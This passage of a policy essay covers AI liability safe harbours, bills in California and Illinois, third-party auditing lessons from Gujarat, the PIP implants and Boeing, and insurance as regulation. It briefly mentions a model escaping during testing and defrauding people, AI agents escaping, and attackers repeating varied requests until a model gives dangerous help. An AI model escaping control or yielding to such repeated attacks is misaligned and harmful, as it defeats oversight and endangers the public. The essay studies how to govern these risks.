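Now suppose the law is so unsettled that a court is equally likely to require the developer to spend nothing or $40 million. The developer then expects to pay for half the expected damage if it spends either $10 million or $20 million. Spending $20 million would leave $2.5 million in expected liability, for a total of $22.5 million. Spending $10 million would leave $9 million, for a total of $19 million. The developer therefore spends $10 million, half the $20 million it should spend.

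A regulator then makes $10 million the legal minimum. The developer already spends that much, but it now knows that no court will accept less, so it expects a court to require $40 million. If it spends less than $40 million, it will have to pay for every accident. It therefore takes all the expected damage into account and does best by spending $20 million, which is the ideal amount even though the legal minimum is only half that.

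Kolstad et al. found that this holds generally. If both liability and regulation are needed, the regulator should set the minimum level of care below the ideal. But if companies already take too much care, a minimum makes matters worse. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Ewerhart and Schmitz, 1998) later completed the argument by adding a mild assumption that it needed.

In 1987, genetic engineering was the standard example of an industry with very uncertain duties. Frontier AI now fits that description, so a legal minimum would probably help. But its effect depends on how developers interpret it. A developer that expected courts to treat compliance as sufficient would do no more than the minimum.

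### What following a standard can do in court

A legislature can control that expectation by choosing the legal effect of its standard. There are four main possibilities.

| Legal effect | Position of a victim who sues for negligence |
|---|---|
| Breach proves fault | Has to show only that the company broke the standard and that this caused the harm |
| Compliance is evidence of care | Can still win, though the jury will take the company's compliance into account |
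| Compliance creates a rebuttable presumption | Loses unless the evidence overcomes the presumption that the company was careful |
| Compliance gives immunity | Loses even with proof that a reasonable company would have done more |

American courts generally combine safety regulations with negligence liability. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* gives an economic reason for this. When an accident kills or badly injures someone, damages never make up for the whole loss, and a regulatory minimum can then support the negligence standard. The minimum should be lower than that standard, so a company that meets it may still be negligent.

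A presumption is harder to evaluate. A victim who sues for negligence already has to prove that the company was careless, so a presumption of care may change little. It matters more if the statute demands unusually strong evidence to overcome it.

The difference between a presumption and immunity can determine whether a company goes beyond the standard. Suppose a developer has met the standard and could avert $60 million in expected damages by spending another $20 million on precautions. If it were fully liable, it would spend the money, for a net saving of $40 million. Under immunity, the spending would save it nothing, so it would stop at the standard and the public would bear the $60 million in expected harm. If a presumption halved the developer's exposure, the $20 million would still save it $30 million in expected damages, so it would take the extra precautions.

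A stronger presumption could fail in the same way as immunity. If it defeated three quarters of the claims, the extra care would save the developer only $15 million, and the developer would do no more than the standard requires. In this example, a presumption preserves the incentive only if it leaves the developer with more than a third of its original exposure. Legislators can't calculate that share in advance, which is a reason to prefer a weak presumption. Van der Merwe and colleagues accept that a legislature may let compliance protect a developer from suits, but advise caution.

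Immunity from liability is easier to defend when someone has examined the particular product closely, as two US Supreme Court decisions on medical devices illustrate. In 1996 the Court let a patient sue over a pacemaker that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared because it was similar to devices already on sale, a type of review that took about 20 hours on average. In 2008 the Court blocked a suit over a heart catheter that had gone through the FDA's full approval process, which took about 1,200 hours. The Court based both decisions on the wording of a federal statute, not on a theory of incentives, but the results are sensible. There is no agreement yet on what a similarly close examination of a frontier model would involve.

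### Ball's proposal for private regulators

Dean Ball, a policy researcher, wants to use protection from lawsuits to attract developers into a system of private regulation. When he published the plan in 2025 he was a fellow at Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes this approach. It works as follows:

1. A legislature creates a government commission that licenses private regulators, which must have technical and legal expertise and be independent of the industry.
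2. Each private regulator publishes safety and security standards. A developer can choose to join, and the regulator audits it once a year.
3. A certified developer is immune from tort suits over harm caused by other people's misuse of its models.
4. The commission periodically audits each private regulator and decides whether to renew its licence.
5. A developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent loses its immunity.
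6. The private regulator can also withdraw the immunity from a developer that breaks its standards.
7. The commission can revoke the licence of a private regulator that was negligent, for instance by ignoring developers' violations.

Despite the immunity, a developer would still be liable if its own model escaped during testing and defrauded people, so the plan wouldn't protect a company in OpenAI's position after the Hugging Face breach. Consumer protection and other statutes would also still apply.

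Ball argues that misuse deserves different treatment because AI is becoming a basic technology like electricity or the telephone. The victim of a telephone fraud can't sue the phone company. Since intelligence is involved in everything people do, he doubts that courts could find a sensible limit to what a developer should have foreseen. He also expects victims to sue whoever has the most money. His example is Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese start-up built partly on one of Anthropic's models. If someone used Manus to cause harm, Anthropic would be the easiest company for an American victim to sue, however little it had to do with the harm.

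The comparison with telephones is only partly convincing. A phone company can't detect fraud without listening to its customers' calls, but frontier developers already screen requests for dangerous use and train their models to refuse some of them. Ball acknowledges that many of the industries with this kind of protection are among the most heavily regulated in the country. The comparison therefore supports exchanging liability for serious oversight, but not removing liability without adding oversight.

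Several private regulators would compete for developers, which Ball hopes will keep costs down and encourage better methods of inspection. Competition also gives developers a reason to look for the most lenient regulator. To counter this, Ball proposes that when the commission revokes a private regulator's licence, every developer that regulator had certified loses its immunity. Developers would then have a reason to avoid a regulator with a poor reputation, because they could lose their protection if another developer caused a disaster under its lax supervision.

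This gives developers an interest in each other's conduct, like the one nuclear operators have, but the commission might hesitate to revoke a private regulator's licence. If most of the leading developers had chosen the same regulator, revocation would expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once, including companies that had done nothing wrong. A statute would also have to specify whether revocation applied to harm that had already happened. If it applied only to later harm, developer B would keep its immunity for the disaster that prompted the revocation.

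Ball suggests some weaker versions. Immunity could cover only accidents that cause less than a set amount of damage, such as $500 million, with a rebuttable presumption or no protection above that amount. Or the rebuttable presumption could replace immunity for all claims, though he expects that some companies would then decline to join.

### The bills in California and Illinois

California state senator Jerry McNerney introduced a version of this plan in 2025 as SB 813, with Fathom's support. The state's attorney general would have licensed the private certifiers, and certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits over injury and property damage. The bill stalled in the Senate's appropriations committee, and California instead passed SB 53, which has no liability shield. Supporters have since taken the idea to other states, in bills that call the certifiers independent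 verification organisations.

Illinois considered a much cruder exchange in SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), which Senator Bill Cunningham filed in February 2026. The bill would have protected developers from liability for "critical harms", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage, through certain weapons or a model's own criminal conduct. To qualify, a developer would have had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a report on its tests. The developer would have lost the protection only if it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

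The bill kept the immunity Ball proposed but left out most of his conditions for it. No outsider had to check the protocol or the tests. Gross negligence would end the immunity under Ball's plan, but in Illinois it would have done so only if it amounted to recklessness. The bill's immunity also covered models that acted on their own, while Ball's covers only misuse by other people. Because the developer had to follow its protocol only "prior to the release", it could apparently have neglected its monitoring afterwards and kept the immunity.

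A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to be bound by the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, or by signing an agreement that let a federal agency test its models. The developer did not have to pass the agency's tests to qualify.

The threshold would have created a perverse incentive. A careless developer whose model seriously injured 99 people could owe damages to all of them, but a developer whose model injured 100 could owe nothing. The bill would also have removed liability for some accidents that liability can still deter, because the richest developers could pay for a $1 billion accident, though lawsuits are a weak deterrent for the largest disasters.

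OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) quotes Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". OpenAI argued that the bill's approach reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Gabriel Weil, who wants more liability for developers, called the trade-off "pretty indefensible" because a company would get nearly complete protection from suits over extreme events for meeting a very weak requirement. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, pointed out that companies engaged in highly dangerous activities usually owe damages whatever their state of mind, and that intent would be very hard to prove in an AI case.

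OpenAI changed its position within weeks. Miller (2026), in *It's just a bill*, relays a report that the company's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in written testimony in May that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". The bill never reached a vote. The Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

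The state then passed a different law, SB 315, which OpenAI also supported, according to Capitol News Illinois. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists mandatory independent audits among the law's distinctive features. Illinois therefore secured outside inspection without offering immunity. This weakens the claim that developers will accept inspection only if they get something in return, although a safe harbour might still help in states that lack the votes for a mandatory rule.

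### Safe harbours already in state law

States have more experience with safe harbours for cybersecurity. Ohio passed the first broad one in 2018. It lets a company that suffers a data breach defend itself against tort claims by showing that its written security programme reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as NIST's. Several states have followed with laws of varying strength, and two have put similar protections into AI laws.

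| Law | What a company gains by following a recognised framework or the statute's own rules |
|---|---|
| Ohio, 2018, and Iowa, 2023 | A defence to tort claims over a data breach |
| Utah, 2021 | A similar defence, unless the company knew of the threat and failed to act in time |
| Connecticut, 2021 | No punitive damages, unless it was grossly negligent or acted wilfully |
| Texas cybersecurity law, 2025 | No punitive damages, for businesses with fewer than 250 employees |
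| Colorado AI Act, as passed in 2024 | A presumption that it took reasonable care to prevent discrimination |
| Texas AI law, 2025 | A defence if it finds and deals with its own violation |

The AI provisions do little about catastrophic harm. Colorado's original act concerned discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. In both states only the attorney general can enforce the law, so these protections don't affect a victim who sues a developer for negligence.

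There is little evidence on whether the cybersecurity laws have changed companies' behaviour. A company proves its compliance in court after a breach, without having to register or pass an inspection first, so nobody has a list of the companies that improved their security because of the law. The incentive is probably modest for large companies. Ohio's defence, for example, doesn't cover claims for breach of contract, or claims that a national retailer's customers in other states bring in their home courts under those states' laws.

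Florida's legislature passed a cybersecurity safe harbour in 2024, but Governor Ron DeSantis vetoed it, partly because it required only substantial compliance with a standard and might have left consumers without an adequate remedy.

### What a safe harbour can buy

The best argument for a safe harbour is that it replaces an unpredictable jury with a standard the company can read in advance. Ball fears that one bad ruling could set the American AI industry back by months. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* supports part of this argument. It argues that the risk of lawsuits can discourage worthwhile innovation when society benefits more than the company that pays for it. The paper concludes that compliance with safety standards should block suits in some situations and only reduce the penalties in others. Those standards rest on information about how risky each company is, which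 a published safety protocol doesn't necessarily provide.

Vaccines are a good precedent. By the 1980s, their manufacturers were struggling to afford or even find liability insurance, and in 1986 Congress limited lawsuits and created the compensation programme. Injured patients can still be paid from a tax on each dose. Ball's plan has no such fund, so the victim of a cyberattack could often sue only the attacker. The need for protection is also less obvious than it was for vaccines, because there is little sign yet that lawsuits have slowed frontier AI development.

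A safe harbour might also make developers more open with inspectors and less afraid to keep records that a victim could use in court. If an auditor has to see the evidence before granting protection, the developer has a reason to look for dangers and write them down. This would be an improvement, because companies have otherwise chosen how much to show outsiders.

However, a company won't pay more for protection than the protection is worth to it. The earlier company with $50 billion in assets had an expected liability of $50 million a year, so complete immunity is worth roughly that much to it. If certification required the $100 million precaution, the company would not join. Customers who preferred certified suppliers could make up some of the difference, as Ball hopes. But the judgment-proof problem limits what an opt-in safe harbour can achieve, just as it limits what liability can achieve.

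Limiting immunity to smaller accidents, as Ball suggests, would preserve whatever deterrence lawsuits provide against the largest ones. But it would block many of the most effective suits, because developers can pay the damages for smaller accidents. Weil's plan to award punitive damages after near misses would also be much less effective, because it depends on victims of smaller accidents suing.

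Standards also go out of date. Ohio gives companies a limited time to comply when a framework changes, which works if someone keeps revising the framework. Frontier developers release new models every few months, so a yearly audit could miss several. Courts can hold a company liable for omitting a new precaution before any standard requires it, as Hand did in the *Hooper* case. If the tugs' owner had been immune for meeting a standard written before radios were practical, it would have owed nothing, and other owners would have had less reason to buy radios.

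## Private auditors and certifiers: who pays them and who checks them

A safe harbour protects the public only if someone checks that the company meets the standard. Governments often leave this to private auditors because they lack the staff to do it themselves. The table shows the five things that then have to go right, using the example of a rule that no employee acting alone should be able to copy a model's weights.

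| Link | What should happen | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The rule lists the systems it covers and what counts as a breach | It asks only for "appropriate" security, so every company passes |
| Auditor | Security experts with no stake in the result do the work | The company picks a firm that it expects to be lenient |
| Access | The auditor can inspect any system and try to copy the weights | The auditor sees only documents that the company selected |
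| Report | Readers learn what the auditor checked, skipped and found | The company narrows the scope or buries a bad report |
| Consequence | A regulator, insurer or customer acts on a bad report | Nobody acts, so a bad report costs the company nothing |

The biggest problem is that companies normally choose and pay their own auditors. Suppose an audit firm earns $3 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the contract for five years. An honest but unfavorable report would probably lose it the contract, which is worth $15 million. A false favorable report has a 5% chance of being discovered, which would cost the firm $100 million in damages and lost clients. The expected cost of lying is therefore $5 million, so the firm is better off lying.

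If the chance of exposure were 20%, dishonesty would have an expected cost of $20 million, more than the $15 million the audit firm could lose by being honest. Honesty would also be the better financial choice if the developer couldn't end the contract, because the firm would no longer risk losing that $15 million. An experiment in India tried both remedies together.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required yearly environmental audits of factories that could pollute heavily. Each factory hired its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollution and report to the state's pollution control board. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the board could take away its licence for false reports. Even so, many auditors were evidently skipping measurements, since factories paid only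 about $480 for an audit, while measuring everything properly cost about $800 at the textile plants that made up most of the market.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the board's help. They listed 633 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat that seemed to need audits, and randomly chose half of the plants in each region for the new system. They then dropped plants from both halves that turned out to be exempt. That left 473 plants, 233 under the new system and 240 under the old one. For the 2009 and 2010 audits, the researchers made four changes at the 233 plants:

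1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. They paid the auditors from a central fund. The flat fee of about $900 covered the cost of proper measurements and left a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the researchers paid for accuracy, judged by these back-checks. The more accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

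Near the end of the second year, the engineers also took readings at some of the plants under the old system, where the auditors didn't expect them to. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the engineers' readings were above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' figures were just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, compared with only 19% of the engineers' figures.

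Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant complied. The new system cut false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully at the plants in the new one, so the improvement didn't come from attracting more honest firms.

The factories responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at the plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Water pollution accounted for most of the fall, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The board saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limits, so a plant slightly above them had little reason to improve. Part of the measured drop comes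 from extremely high readings at a few plants under the old system. Capping those readings reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think the readings were genuine.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests these payments helped. The changes also support each other. For example, if nobody repeated the readings, a plant could still bribe an auditor it hadn't chosen.

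Gujarat's board adopted much of the new system. 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations of development programmes, records that in 2012 the board approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks by academic experts, and that it introduced them in January 2015. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, the new guidelines require random assignment.

The Gujarat experiment is the best available evidence that an auditor's incentives change what the auditor reports. In pollution auditing, unlike in AI, a second engineer can measure the same chimney with the same instruments, and the emissions limit is a published number. Gujarat also had a regulator that acted on violations. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the water or electricity of about 10% of the plants.

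### The PIP breast implants

In the European Union, manufacturers of many medical devices choose and pay the private certifiers that decide whether those devices can go on sale. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) used the German certifier TÜV Rheinland from 1997. PIP filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. About 300,000 women around the world had received PIP implants by the time France took them off the market in 2010.

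TÜV announced its visits in advance, which gave PIP's staff time to hide the industrial silicone. It reviewed the company's design documents and quality system but didn't test finished implants. TÜV could have learned from PIP's purchase records that the company was buying too little approved gel for the number of implants it made. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures.

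TÜV's lack of access mattered more than any lack of technical skill, because the ability to test silicone doesn't help a certifier that never takes a sample. The rules didn't clearly require TÜV to take one. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits or test devices, although they had to act on signs that a device might not comply. A French appeals court nevertheless found TÜV negligent in 2021.

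The EU now requires certifiers of medical devices to visit each manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years and to test samples. Experts from the European Commission and several countries also jointly inspect the certifiers, which national authorities had often supervised loosely. Many certifiers gave up or lost their licences under the stricter rules. The rest couldn't finish the work in time, so in 2023 the EU gave manufacturers several more years to get new certificates. A country that introduces strict AI audits before it has enough good auditors could face the same choice between delaying products and delaying the rules.

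### Boeing and the 737 MAX

American aviation law lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegate certification work to an aircraft maker's own employees. The purpose is sensible, because the people who know most about a new aircraft usually work for its manufacturer. At Boeing, about 1,500 employees did this work, and an FAA office of about 45 people supervised them. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure.

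Boeing equipped the 737 MAX with software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without pilot input. During development, Boeing made MCAS about four times as powerful, but key FAA officials didn't learn of the change. The FAA had delegated much of the safety assessment to Boeing, and it let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and faulty readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

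Unlike most AI auditors, the FAA had a legal right to any information it wanted, but it had too few engineers who understood the whole system and knew what to ask for. A regulator that delegates most of its technical work can gradually lose the ability to judge whether the delegates are doing it well.

In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the individual manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, and barred it from delegating its review of certain critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions. Manufacturers must also disclose more about safety-critical systems, and managers who interfere with the delegated employees can face penalties. In 2024 an expert panel required by Congress found that Boeing had reduced, but not eliminated, the opportunities for retaliation against these employees.

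### Regulatory markets

PIP could choose its certifier, and Boeing's certifiers were its own employees. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), by Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the law professor Gillian Hadfield, proposes letting companies choose among private regulators that the government licenses. The government would set an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for driverless cars, and license regulators that could show their methods achieve it. Every company would have to hire one of these regulators and obey its rules.

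The private regulators would compete on price and on the quality of their methods. One might inspect code while another monitored cars on the road, and the government would not need to know in advance which method worked better. Ball's licensed certifiers would compete similarly, but his plan would attract developers by offering protection from lawsuits, while Clark and Hadfield would make participation compulsory.

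Competition could also reward leniency. Suppose a strict regulator charges a developer $20 million a year and makes it spend $100 million on precautions. A lax one charges $25 million and requires only $30 million. The developer saves $65 million by choosing the lax regulator, even though its fee is higher. Strict regulators lose clients until they relax their rules or leave the market.

Clark and Hadfield's main remedy is for the government to audit the regulators' results and withdraw the licence of any that miss the target. The government would also have to keep regulators independent of the companies they oversee and prevent any one regulator from becoming too important to close. How the government pays regulators also matters. Bova, Di Stefano and Han modelled this in *Both Eyes Open* (2023). They warn against paying regulators only when they catch a violation, because companies adjust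 their behaviour to the regulators' effort, which leaves regulators with less reason to develop better methods. They recommend paying regulators by default and withholding the money from those that miss violations they should have caught.

Private regulation works best when the government can measure results quickly. American drivers have slightly more than one fatal accident per 100 million miles. If a private regulator's driverless cars covered a billion miles a year and had twice that rate, the government would see more than 20 fatal accidents instead of about 12, and could begin to suspect a problem within a year. But a private regulator that allowed a 1% yearly chance of an AI catastrophe would probably go decades without one. The government would have to judge it by test results and near misses, so it would need many of the technical skills that the scheme was meant to make unnecessary.

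### What AI auditors can check

An auditor can test whether an AI model finds flaws in software or gives useful advice on growing a virus. It can also check who has permission to copy the weights and whether a company followed its own procedure before a release. The probability of a catastrophe is much harder to measure. Even a model's refusals are unstable. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites research in which leading language models switched between refusing and obeying harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time after small changes in formatting. A tester who tries only one version of each request could pass an unsafe model.

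According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), most outside assessments use only public information and products. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that test or certify AI systems and would benefit from more audits. Developers that do share private information usually negotiate a separate contract each time, on terms the public rarely sees, and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. METR's reviews of Anthropic went deeper, but they also depended on terms Anthropic had agreed to.

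Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, so that readers can tell how much an audit proves:

- Level 1 matches the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mainly describe particular systems.
- Level 2 gives the auditor more private information and covers the company as a whole, including its security and its use of unreleased models. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach this level soon.
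- Levels 3 and 4 would take even less on trust. At level 4 the auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company. Neither level is feasible yet.

Nobody can currently give a frontier developer the kind of audit that would reliably have caught PIP. Surprise visits and staff interviews would still make deception harder. An auditor could also compare records that the company would have to falsify separately, such as its computing bills and its list of training runs.

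The lack of shared **pass marks** is another weak point. An accountant checks a company's books against published rules, and Gujarat's auditors had legal limits for each pollutant. AI developers set their own danger thresholds, and there is no agreed limit on how likely a dangerous failure may be. An auditor can confirm that two developers each followed their own frameworks even if one accepts ten times the risk the other does. The White House accord doesn't solve this, because it covers whether a company's controls work, and each company will set its own minimum standards for them.

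**Audits of AI systems also go out of date quickly.** Brundage and colleagues note that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. They propose attaching conditions to each finding and cancelling it automatically when those conditions no longer hold. Auditors could periodically review things that change slowly, such as how a company makes safety decisions, and do an extra review after a new release or a serious incident.

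Someone also has to check the auditors. After the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress created a nonprofit board in 2002 that decides who can audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, with standards that the government approves. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would also certify auditors, but its founders are three of the companies those auditors would examine. A developer that can't pick a lenient auditor could still benefit if the accreditation body certifies lenient ones.

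### What "independent" means in the White House accord

The accord calls for an "independent external auditor or evaluator", according to Mascellino's summary of the two-page text. In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article for *Fortune*, Desai (2026) complains that the accord doesn't define who qualifies, what independence requires or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai gives the example of a firm that evaluates safety controls it helped a developer design. Even an honest firm would find it awkward to report that its own work had failed.

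Avani Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, wants minimum qualifications for auditors, disclosure of their business relationships, published methods and independent reviews of their work. Schellman sells AI assurance, so rules that required accredited auditors would bring it business and might exclude some of its competitors, but the gap she describes is real.

In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another auditor also asks for rules, partly to protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. That auditor has a commercial interest too, but Gujarat shows the worry is justified, because the usual price there was too low to pay for an honest audit.

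The harder disagreement is over whether auditors can be independent when their clients pay them. Audit firms such as Schellman generally treat conflict-of-interest rules as a way to protect independence under that arrangement. Brundage and colleagues would add waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and standard contracts that make it harder to shop for a favourable auditor. They also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on their clients. The evidence from Gujarat supports going at least that far, because auditors there lied even though the old rules limited how long they could serve a client.

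METR has said that it doesn't take payment from developers for its evaluations, though some have given it free access to models and computing credits. This removes most of the financial conflict. But a developer can still deny METR access in the future, and the risk of losing access could influence an unpaid evaluator just as the risk of losing a contract influences a paid one.

Desai observes that technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while professional auditors know how to test a company's internal controls, and neither can do the whole job. She welcomes a joint service from the American accountants' professional body and a company called AIUC that combines a standard security audit with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. A developer might need a similar partnership to audit both its models and its management.

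The six signatories could copy much of Gujarat's system without a new law. If each audit cost $5 million, they could pay $30 million a year into a common fund and let an outside body assign the auditors. With so few qualified firms, the assignment couldn't be very random, and a developer would reasonably object to an auditor that also advised a rival. But the developer still couldn't dismiss an auditor over a bad report, which matters more than the randomness. A second team could repeat a sample of the tests.

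Congress could also define independence in law. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a June 2026 discussion draft from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, puts independent verification in the same subtitle as transparency and whistleblower protections.

### Certifying a failure rate

Levy and Perl would give auditors a numerical pass mark. A public authority would first set a limit on how often a system may fail and decide which variations in its inputs the limit covers. They compare this to a speed limit, which society sets knowing that some accidents will still happen. A tester would then check statistically whether the system meets the limit, without seeing its weights or code.

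Suppose the authority allows one failure in 1,000 requests. In the simplest version of such a test, the tester draws about 4,600 requests at random and passes the system only if it handles all of them without failure. A system that fails at or above the allowed rate would have at most about a 1% chance of passing, so a pass shows with 99% confidence that the rate is below the limit. For a limit of one in a billion, which is similar to the hourly limit aviation sets for failures of its most critical functions, the tester would need about 4.6 billion requests.

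Levy and Perl's method is meant to require fewer samples by using more information from each one. The tester makes small random changes to an input and records how much confidence the system assigns to its most likely wrong answer. If these scores follow a bell curve, the tester can estimate how often the system would choose a wrong answer, even if it never does so during the test. In small networks where researchers could calculate the exact rate, the estimates were within 1%.

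The method then averages such estimates over many inputs, and here the problem of rare failures returns. Levy and Perl use a formula called Hoeffding's inequality to limit the error in the average. With *n* inputs and 99% confidence, the error *t* satisfies

*t* = √(ln 100 ÷ 2*n*)

To get *t* down to one in a billion, a tester would need about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ inputs, far more than anyone could run. The approach is practical for limits such as one in 1,000, but not for the one-in-a-billion limit in Levy and Perl's example of an automatic braking system.

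When testers of language models simulate typing errors, the scores often don't follow a bell curve, so the formal guarantee no longer holds. In one comparison the estimates were still within 0.2 percentage points of the truth, but a regulator couldn't treat that as a general guarantee. The scores usually do follow a bell curve when testers replace words with synonyms, so a certificate could cover those changes.

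The certificate's most serious limit for catastrophic risk is that it covers random failures but not deliberate attacks. If a model gives dangerous help once in a million random variations of a request, an attacker who automates a million attempts has about a 63% chance of getting it, and a clever attacker would need fewer attempts.

Levy and Perl's proposal fixes one of the problems with AI audits. Because the limit and the sampling method are public, a second tester can repeat the test and expose a false certificate, as the engineers did in Gujarat. The authority would still have to choose the right thing to measure. Levy and Perl admire aviation's software standard and say that no commercial crash has been attributed to a failure in software certified under it. The 737 MAX crashes are not exceptions only because the MCAS software worked as specified, and the flaw was in the specification.

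## Insurance as a private regulator

An insurer has to pay for accidents at the companies it covers, so it has a better reason to look closely for carelessness than an auditor, who usually loses nothing by passing a careless company unless someone exposes the mistake. The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue in the Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation* that government regulators generally have no information advantage and aren't paid for performance. Insurers might therefore supervise AI developers better than a government agency could, or at least provide some supervision while no agency exists.

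### How an insurer can make a company safer

In *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, Baker and Swedloff identify seven ways liability insurers act like regulators. The table shows the ones most important for a dangerous technology.

| What the insurer does | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Assesses the risk | Records of past losses, or a good model of how accidents happen |
| Charges careful companies less | A way to see how careful each company is |
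| Makes certain precautions a condition of cover | Evidence that those precautions work |
| Inspects the company during the policy | Access, engineers and a policy large enough to justify the expense |
| Refuses to cover dangerous companies | Rivals that won't cover them either, and companies that can't operate uninsured |

The company must also expect to pay for the harm if it is uninsured, or it has little reason to buy insurance. The Institute for Law & AI warns in its comments on a Californian policy report that insurance probably won't work without liability (*Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, 2025).

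Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of causing a $500 million accident, and could halve that chance by spending $3 million a year on isolating its test machines. Without insurance, isolation saves it $5 million a year in expected damages, so it isolates the machines. If it then buys full cover for a fixed premium, isolation saves it nothing, and it stops. Economists call this loss of incentive moral hazard. An insurer that can check the machines will offer $5 million off the premium for isolating them, and the developer will start again, which returns the chance of an accident to 1% a year, the same as without insurance.

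Insurance works better when the company would otherwise have too little reason to be careful. Suppose the same developer owns only $100 million. Isolation would then save it just $1 million a year, too little to justify the expense, which is the judgment-proof problem again. If the law required it to buy $500 million of cover, the $5 million discount would make isolation worthwhile.

### Where insurers have reduced harm

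Trout, who works for a company that sells AI insurance, builds a theory on this distinction. Insurance can make the public safer only where something already distorts companies' decisions, such as limited assets, fierce competition, overconfidence or the hope of a government rescue. How much of that potential insurers achieve depends on four things:

- **The policyholder.** Insurers put more work into a few large companies than into many small customers.
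- **The risk.** They do better when the law is clear about who pays and when claims arrive soon after the mistake. Asbestos claims arrived decades later, when higher premiums could no longer change anyone's behaviour.
- **The insurer.** Specialists do better than general insurers, and mutuals, which belong to their policyholders, do best.
- **The market.** An insurer that pays for safety research wants to keep the benefit, which is easier if it has few competitors.

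Car insurers met enough of these conditions to accomplish a lot. They jointly funded a research institute, developed crash tests long before the federal safety agency did, and lobbied for compulsory airbags. Trout also cites an American study of drivers who let their insurers monitor them in return for possible discounts. These drivers were already safer than average, and became 30% safer still.

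Underground fuel tanks provide a more direct test, because some American states paid for leaks from a public fund and others left that to private insurers. Yin, Kunreuther and White, whose work Trout cites, found that costly leaks fell by more than a fifth when a state closed its fund and tank owners had to rely on private insurance. Insurers charged more for old, leak-prone tanks, so owners replaced them.

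Insurers have even priced some rare disasters well. A 1981 study inferred from nuclear plant premiums that insurers expected serious core damage about once in every 400 years of reactor operation. An earlier government report had estimated once in 20,000 years. Later accident data were closer to the insurers' estimate. The comparison slightly favors the insurers, because the government's estimate dates from before Three Mile Island and the premium study from after it.

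Insurers have dealt very badly with dangers they hadn't thought about. Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, American commercial policies typically covered terrorism at no extra charge. The attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion, and many then excluded terrorism or raised their prices steeply. The price of each dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold. In the Covid-19 pandemic, life insurers coped fairly well because they had modelled pandemics, but business-interruption insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily.

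An insurer might eventually set a sensible price for the risk that an AI agent escapes or a model is stolen, since people already study both. It would be much less likely to charge for a danger that nobody has described.

### The case against relying on insurers

The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in 2022 that proponents of insurance as regulation credit insurers with fixing a problem that insurance itself creates. In the first example above, the insurer's inspection and discount only offset the moral hazard that its policy had created. Abraham and Schwarcz call this damage control and think it describes nearly everything that insurers do about their customers' behaviour. To count as regulation, insurance would have to reduce the risk below what it would be without insurance.

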